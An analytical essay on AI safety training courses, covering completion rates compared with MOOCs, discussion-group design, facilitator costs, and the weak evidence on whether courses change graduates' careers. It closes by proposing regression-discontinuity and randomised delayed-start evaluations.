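The programme's website now lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 rounds of AI safety courses. The figures are on the page for the Better Futures Fellowship, which ran from 31 August to 1 November 2026 and was not for newcomers. AI Safety Collab's *AIS Collab is piloting an AGI preparedness course* explains that the fellowship uses the same infrastructure as the earlier courses, so the team could presumably run an introductory course again.

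The fellowship's design suggests that its organisers had learned how to make groups easier to run. They cap the main reading at about an hour a week and ask each fellow to paste a short written exercise into a shared document before the meeting. The facilitator then works through timed activities based on what people have written. This takes less preparation and expertise than leading an open discussion, and the facilitator can see at once who has done the work.

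### Would they have finished alone?

Completion rates for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which people mostly study by themselves, are much lower than any of these figures. About 5% of ordinary participants earned a certificate across 12 courses from Harvard and MIT, according to Harvard Gazette's *Massive study on MOOCs* (2015). *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined six years of data from the two universities' courses, and EdSurge's *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining as Providers Pivot* (2019) reports that completion had declined.

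But in the same Harvard and MIT courses, 59% of participants who paid between $50 and $250 for a certificate with an identity check earned one. That is close to AI Safety Collab's 63%, even though these participants weren't placed in small groups. They probably meant to finish when they signed up, and paying may have given them another reason to.

Even when no money is involved, people who intend to finish a course are more likely to do so. Justin Reich asked nearly 80,000 people taking nine Harvard courses what they hoped to do. The CITE (2014), an education blog, reports that 19.5% of those who intended to finish did so, compared with 5.4% of those who never intended to. Many people sign up for a MOOC just to watch a couple of lectures, so it makes little sense to count them as failures.

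An application form removes many people who are only curious before a discussion group begins. Suppose 1,000 people find a course, of whom 100 are committed and 900 are only curious. However they study, 60% of the committed people and 2% of the curious ones will finish. If all 1,000 enrol in a self-paced version, 78 finish, or about 8%. Now suppose the course has a discussion group and an application form instead, and all the committed people but only 50 of the curious ones apply. Of those 150, 61 finish, or about 41%. The completion rate is about five times as high, even though the group has no effect on anyone in this example.

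The requirements also differ, since a MOOC may require people to pass assessments to get a certificate, while a discussion group may only require them to attend often enough. MOOC completion rates usually count everyone who registers, so the fairest AI Safety Collab figure to compare them with is the share of applicants who finish, 25% or 46%, rather than the share of attenders.

A provider with more suitable applicants than places could measure what the groups add by assigning the places at random and giving the remaining applicants the same readings and deadlines without a group. BlueDot rejects enough applicants to run such a trial.

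Some evidence suggests that lighter kinds of support don't replace a group. Researchers from Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities followed a quarter of a million online students from 2016 to 2019 and tried measures such as surveys that helped students plan their studies. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) describes the results as no "magic bullet". A facilitator on a call with six people, by contrast with a planning survey, can notice when one of them stops turning up.

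### What participants say they get

In feedback on BlueDot's June 2024 course, participants often said discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. They liked an exercise in which each person learns one topic, then partners take turns teaching each other. Some found the session plans repetitive towards the end, and discussions of governance tended to centre on the United States.

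The German participants rated the feeling of community highest, with an average of 8.9 out of 10 in winter and 9.1 in summer. They rated the sessions 4.2 and 4 out of 5. Few people answered these surveys, and those who had stopped coming were probably less likely to reply.

BlueDot's project phase gives a better idea of how accountability works. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in the June round. For that round, BlueDot began keeping people in the same group for their projects instead of reshuffling them, and facilitators asked everyone to set goals and report on them. Many participants said this was the main benefit of the project meetings. However, BlueDot introduced templates for the proposal and the write-up at the same time, and those may have helped just as much. Hardly anyone signed up for its optional coworking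 events, so offering people a time to work together was not enough.

Dropouts can also disrupt a group, a problem self-paced students don't have. As people left, BlueDot had to break up its smallest groups and move the remaining members to other groups, sometimes at a different time of the week. This frustrated some participants and facilitators, including people who had kept attending. BlueDot gave one group little warning and no chance to continue, which it later said was probably a mistake.

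### Reading in the meeting

Discussions work badly when half the group hasn't read the text, so in 2022 student organisers at Harvard and MIT moved all the reading into the meetings. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how they expanded the original AGI Safety Fundamentals course from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour ones, in which participants ate, read and talked.

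The organisers thought people understood the texts much better when they read them during the meeting, possibly because they were no longer rushing to finish beforehand. The discussions also improved, since everyone had just read the same thing. The longer meetings didn't seem to tire people, perhaps because they alternated between reading and talking.

The new version was scheduled to take participants 20 hours, in ten long meetings, down from 24.5 hours for seven weeks of calls plus two hours of reading a week. Participants therefore probably read less too. But the facilitator's time in meetings nearly doubled, from 10.5 hours to 20.

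Facilitated discussion groups didn't stop people leaving. About 130 people joined the 13 groups that autumn, and about 60 were still coming when the organisers wrote their update, before the course had finished. MIT lost more than Harvard, which the organisers thought might be because MIT started later and had no office. They also regretted leaving the technical material that many participants liked best until weeks seven and eight, when a lot of people had already gone.

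Other student organisers agree about reading. The Atlas team's 2025 appeal on Manifund refers to a 2024 retrospective by people at 13 university groups. These organisers were "very confident" that groups should read during sessions, because many participants don't read carefully at home and a text is easier to remember and discuss when everyone has just finished it. In a vote on the idea, nine agreed and two disagreed. They were slightly less sure about printing the readings, which makes it easier to write notes and keeps people off their phones and laptops.

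Their confidence comes from experience, as none of them seems to have formally compared the two methods. They also called all their advice rough early guesses and noted that many groups, perhaps most, still set reading as homework. The Atlas team overstates the evidence when it describes printed materials as "shown to increase retention".

The advice suits a student society with a free room and volunteers better than an online course that pays facilitators by the hour. An online group could save money by spending the first hour of a call reading together without the facilitator, though participants distracted by other tabs would benefit less.

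### What a group of six costs

BlueDot now pays facilitators $250 a session for three hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion, according to BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*. Its AGI Strategy course has five sessions, so a facilitator earns $1,250 for leading one group, or about $208 per participant in a group of six. If four of the six finish, roughly the share who attended BlueDot's eighth session in June 2024, the cost is about $313 for each person who finishes.

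The table makes the same calculation for other courses. It covers only the facilitator's pay.

| Course | Pay for one group | Per participant, if six start | Per finisher, if four finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, AGI Strategy | $1,250 | $208 | $313 |
| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety | $1,500 | $250 | $375 |
| BlueDot, older AISF course with project phase | £1,180 | £197 | £295 |
| CAIS, Introduction to ML Safety | $1,000 | $167 | $250 |
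| Atlas team's plan for paid groups | €1,250 | €208 | €313 |
| AI Safety Collab, winter 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Facilitating the older BlueDot course took about five hours a week for 14 weeks, including training. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* listed pay of £27 to £40 an hour, depending on how well the facilitator knew the material and how many groups they led.

The CAIS figure comes from the Atlas team's appeal. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety itself offered facilitators about $30 an hour for two to four hours a week over eight weeks, or $480 to $960 in total. It also promised a $1,000 stipend to each participant who finished and could legally work in the United States. If four participants in a group of six qualified, their stipends would have cost at least four times as much as the facilitator.

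The Atlas team planned to pay five facilitators €25 an hour for five hours a week over ten weeks. That comes to €6,250, although the appeal gives the total as €12,000. The table uses the hourly rate.

A provider can lower these costs by giving a facilitator more than one group. BlueDot pays $150 a session for each extra group, because the preparation is mostly done. Two groups of six on AGI Strategy cost $2,000 for 12 people, or $167 per person. A group of ten costs even less, at $125 per person, but in a two-hour call each person could speak for at most 12 minutes, compared with 20 in a group of six.

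Facilitators are only part of the cost. The German organisers estimate that their course took 9 to 10 hours of work for each person who completed it, apparently including the moderators' time. At that rate, a group that starts with six people and finishes with four would need 36 to 40 hours. At the $50 an hour that BlueDot pays its facilitators, that time would be worth $1,800 to $2,000, or $300 to $333 for each person who started. A programme that relies on volunteers avoids this expense but has to find people willing to give the hours each round.

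Even small payments to facilitators can be hard to fund. AI Safety Cape Town ran a pilot course with 18 volunteer facilitators, and 76 participants completed it. In *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, Hyams asked donors on Manifund for $220 per facilitator, or about $52 per participant who finished, but raised nothing.

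## Is there evidence that these courses change what people do?

Whether a facilitated course is worth its cost depends on what people do afterwards, but providers have published much more about whether participants liked their courses.

Suppose Maya takes a course and gives it 9 out of 10. A month later she can still explain specification gaming, and in the autumn she starts a job testing AI models. Her satisfaction, learning, and work in the field are separate outcomes, and none of them shows the course's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without it. If she had already lined up the job before the course, the course may not have affected her career.

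### Satisfaction and learning

Satisfaction is easier to measure than changes in behaviour. On average, participants in AI Safety Collab's German programme rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.8 out of 10 in winter 2023 and 7 in summer 2024. Organisers can use scores like these to spot problems, but people can enjoy a course and learn little from it.

Most published evidence on learning is students' own opinion of how much they learned. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) evaluated a seven-week classroom course at a university in Japan, with one 3.5-hour session a week and no programming. The 35 students worked in groups to identify how an AI system might fail, plan a test for that failure and propose a remedy.

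Nineteen students answered an anonymous survey at the end of the course. Sixteen said they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen were satisfied with the course. Some asked for coding or for fewer guest lectures. One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, though one strong group's work doesn't show what a typical student learned.

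Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond to the survey. They did not test students before and after the course or have the final reports graded blind, so they cannot say how much students improved or whether the course was the cause. The survey is not enough to support their claim that the course design is effective. They plan to add before-and-after checks and to score students' work against set criteria.

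### When most people don't answer

In surveys by AI Safety Collab's organisers in Germany, about a quarter of respondents in each round were interested in a career in AI safety. Half of the winter respondents said they would not have engaged with AI safety material or programmes without the course. A quarter of the summer respondents said they would not have taken part in AI safety initiatives without it.

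AIS Collab Germany summarises this as 25% to 50% of participants, but most participants did not answer. The table shows how much the result depends on those who did not answer.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Answered the survey | About 18 | About 8 |
| Said they would not otherwise have engaged | About 9 (50%) | About 2 (25%) |
| True share if this applied to no non-respondents | 14% | 3% |
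| True share if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to say so | 32% | 14% |
| True share if this applied to all non-respondents | 86% | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the surveys alone can't rule them out. It isn't clear whether the surveys overstate or understate the course's effect. People who were already keen on AI safety may have been more willing to fill in a form, and they would have found another way into the field. If so, the course reached more new people than the survey suggests. On careers, the reported share is probably too high, because people who had lost interest had little reason to reply.

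The fall from 50% to 25% means little, because the figure would have been 50% again if two more people in summer had given the other answer. The organisers recommended following up with participants after three months, which would at least show whether people who planned an internship or a thesis had started one.

### What graduates did next

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives more detailed career figures. The team received 450 applications and made 342 offers. By 2024, 123 participants, or 37%, were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began.

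BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the 105 new people would not be working on AI safety without the course. It says it helped the other 85 find opportunities and do better in their jobs.

BlueDot based this estimate on survey answers from 2024 and the career plans people had described when they applied. Plans written before the course are better evidence than memories of them two years later, but plans also change for reasons unrelated to the course. For example, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and someone who had no thought of working on AI safety that spring might have become interested without taking the course.

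BlueDot's percentage implies that about 330 people took the course, of whom roughly 312 were not already working in the field. BlueDot is in effect estimating that 27% of those 312 would have entered the field without the course. The next table shows how much the result changes if that share is slightly different, using BlueDot's cost of about £440 per student.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Extra people because of the course | Cost per extra person |
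|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 | £3,400 |
| 27% (BlueDot's estimate) | 20 | £7,300 |
| 30% | 11 | £13,200 |

Most of these costs would be low for recruiting a skilled professional, so the course could have been good value even if BlueDot was somewhat too optimistic. But if 34% would have entered anyway, the course added nobody.

BlueDot Impact now gives much less detail. It states on its home page that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't explain there what counts as impactful or how it got the figure. The quarter could be a share of all graduates or only of those who replied. If 400 of 1,000 graduates replied and 100 of them had such a role, that would be 25% of respondents, but BlueDot would know of roles for only 10% of its graduates.

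Other training organisations have the same problem. *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* explains that Generation, a job-training charity, used to leave graduates it had lost touch with out of its employment rate. This is standard practice, but Generation changed its formula, which lowered the rate slightly.

Some graduates of introductory courses go on to research fellowships, where career outcomes look even better. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, reports that 80% now work in AI safety. Fellowships choose people who are already close to a career in the field, so this figure is very weak evidence of how an introductory course affects newcomers.

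### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their results. Most were fellowships or other research programmes. The 17 included BlueDot but not the CAIS courses or the Atlas.

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on what participants told them. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on, and only one published its full cost per outcome.

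The auditor also pointed out that even a perfect survey of participants would not show whether a course had added anyone to the field. A course might lead Maya to apply for her job when the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied, and who else had reached the final stage.

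Ryan Kidd, the grantmaker who helped the Atlas get started, also works for MATS, a research fellowship that matches people with experienced mentors. Kidd has said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that this has value even if they would have arrived eventually. In a MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. The combined figure is hard to interpret because someone who answered "possibly" may think the paper would most likely have appeared anyway.

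Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had investigated MATS in detail several times but never shared the results. Kidd expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, funders may know more than is public, but students can't use those findings to choose a course, and outsiders can't check them.

ML4Good, the bootcamp programme that uses the Atlas, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had used only in a funding application. Its staff said the assessment included a response rate, a full cost per outcome, and an attempt to account for people who hadn't replied. It had no comparison group, but staff hoped to add one for their next cohort.

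Jamie Bernardi, who ran AISF at BlueDot, was more pessimistic, writing in 2024 that an organiser will "never know the counterfactual" because people who take a course are already interested. This is a good argument against relying on graduates' careers alone as evidence, but a comparison group of other applicants would share much of that interest.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

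The auditor's remedy is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above a selective programme's admission mark with those who scored just below it. The two groups are probably very similar, so if those admitted do noticeably better later, the programme is a likely reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a course admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. Eighteen months later, 30% of those admitted work in AI safety, compared with 8% of those rejected. This gap of 22 percentage points combines the effect of the course with the effect of choosing stronger applicants. But among 60 people who scored 70 to 72, 15 (25%) work in the field, compared with 12 (20%) among 60 who scored 67 to 69, a gap of only five points. A full analysis would also model how outcomes change with the score on each side of the cutoff.

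This works best when small differences in score are mostly noise, and the auditor cites some evidence that they are. A senior researcher looked back at earlier impressions of 60 junior researchers and rated them again on a ten-point scale. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. A programme that chooses between applicants whose scores differ by a tenth of a point is therefore choosing almost at random.

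The study could be cheap because programmes already hold the scores, and many people list their jobs on LinkedIn. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data this way. The auditor suggests adding a consent checkbox to future application forms.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle. With 60 people in each group, the five-point gap in the example has a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +20 points, so the course might have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, an evaluator would need about 1,100 people in each group. The auditor proposes pooling several programmes, which would give a more precise estimate of their average effect but less information about any one of them.

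The method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. A commenter who works with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp for 15 people is run mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and comparing people near the cutoff wouldn't show how much the bootcamp helps the strongest applicants.

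BlueDot is the obvious introductory course for comparing accepted and rejected applicants because it turns away so many people. But those it rejects can still read its materials or join another group. If many do, the comparison will measure what a place at BlueDot adds to those alternatives, rather than the full effect of learning about AI safety.

The design would be useless for courses that accept nearly everyone, because there would be too few rejected applicants to compare with participants. AI Safety Collab's German organisers turned away only one applicant in summer 2024. The Atlas and the CAIS course on Coursera don't select their readers at all.

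### Courses without a cutoff

A course that admits everyone can still run a randomised comparison by varying when people start. Suppose 200 people sign up for a five-week course, and the organiser randomly picks 100 to start in January and 100 to start in March. Just before the March group begins, all 200 take the same test and report any courses or jobs they have applied for since signing up.

If test scores typically vary by about 15 points, 100 people in each half would give a good chance of detecting a difference of six points. The organiser would have to include everyone assigned a January place, even those who dropped out, because those who finish may be more motivated than the March group as a whole. Once the March group has taken the course, there is no untaught group left to compare with, so the trial can measure effects on early steps such as applications but not on careers two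 years later.

AI Safety Collab also has enough groups to assign some at random to the Atlas and others to a set of articles. Comparing the groups would show which material teaches better, but not whether either is better than no course.

Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a trial of a similar course. The organisation ran a free-standing online course of about nine weeks on helping animals effectively and planning a career. It randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants and told the others it could not offer them a place. It publicly registered its plans beforehand and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

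The invited group seemed to have made more promising changes to their career plans, but their attitudes had not clearly changed. Animal Advocacy Careers called this tentative evidence of a benefit. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

Only 42 of the 161 people invited (26%) completed the whole course. If the course helped only those who finished, a 20-point improvement among them would appear as a difference of about five points between the full groups, which is much harder to detect.

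Uninvited applicants were also less likely than invited ones to answer the later survey, so the groups were less similar than when they were drawn. Checking LinkedIn avoided much of this problem, and those results looked promising too. But the check came only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is early for a career change.

An AI safety course that starts one group later than another could get more answers to its second survey by requiring the later group to complete it before they begin. It could ask the earlier group to complete the survey before receiving a certificate, much as CAIS did with its stipends in 2022, but it would still have to follow up with people who dropped out.
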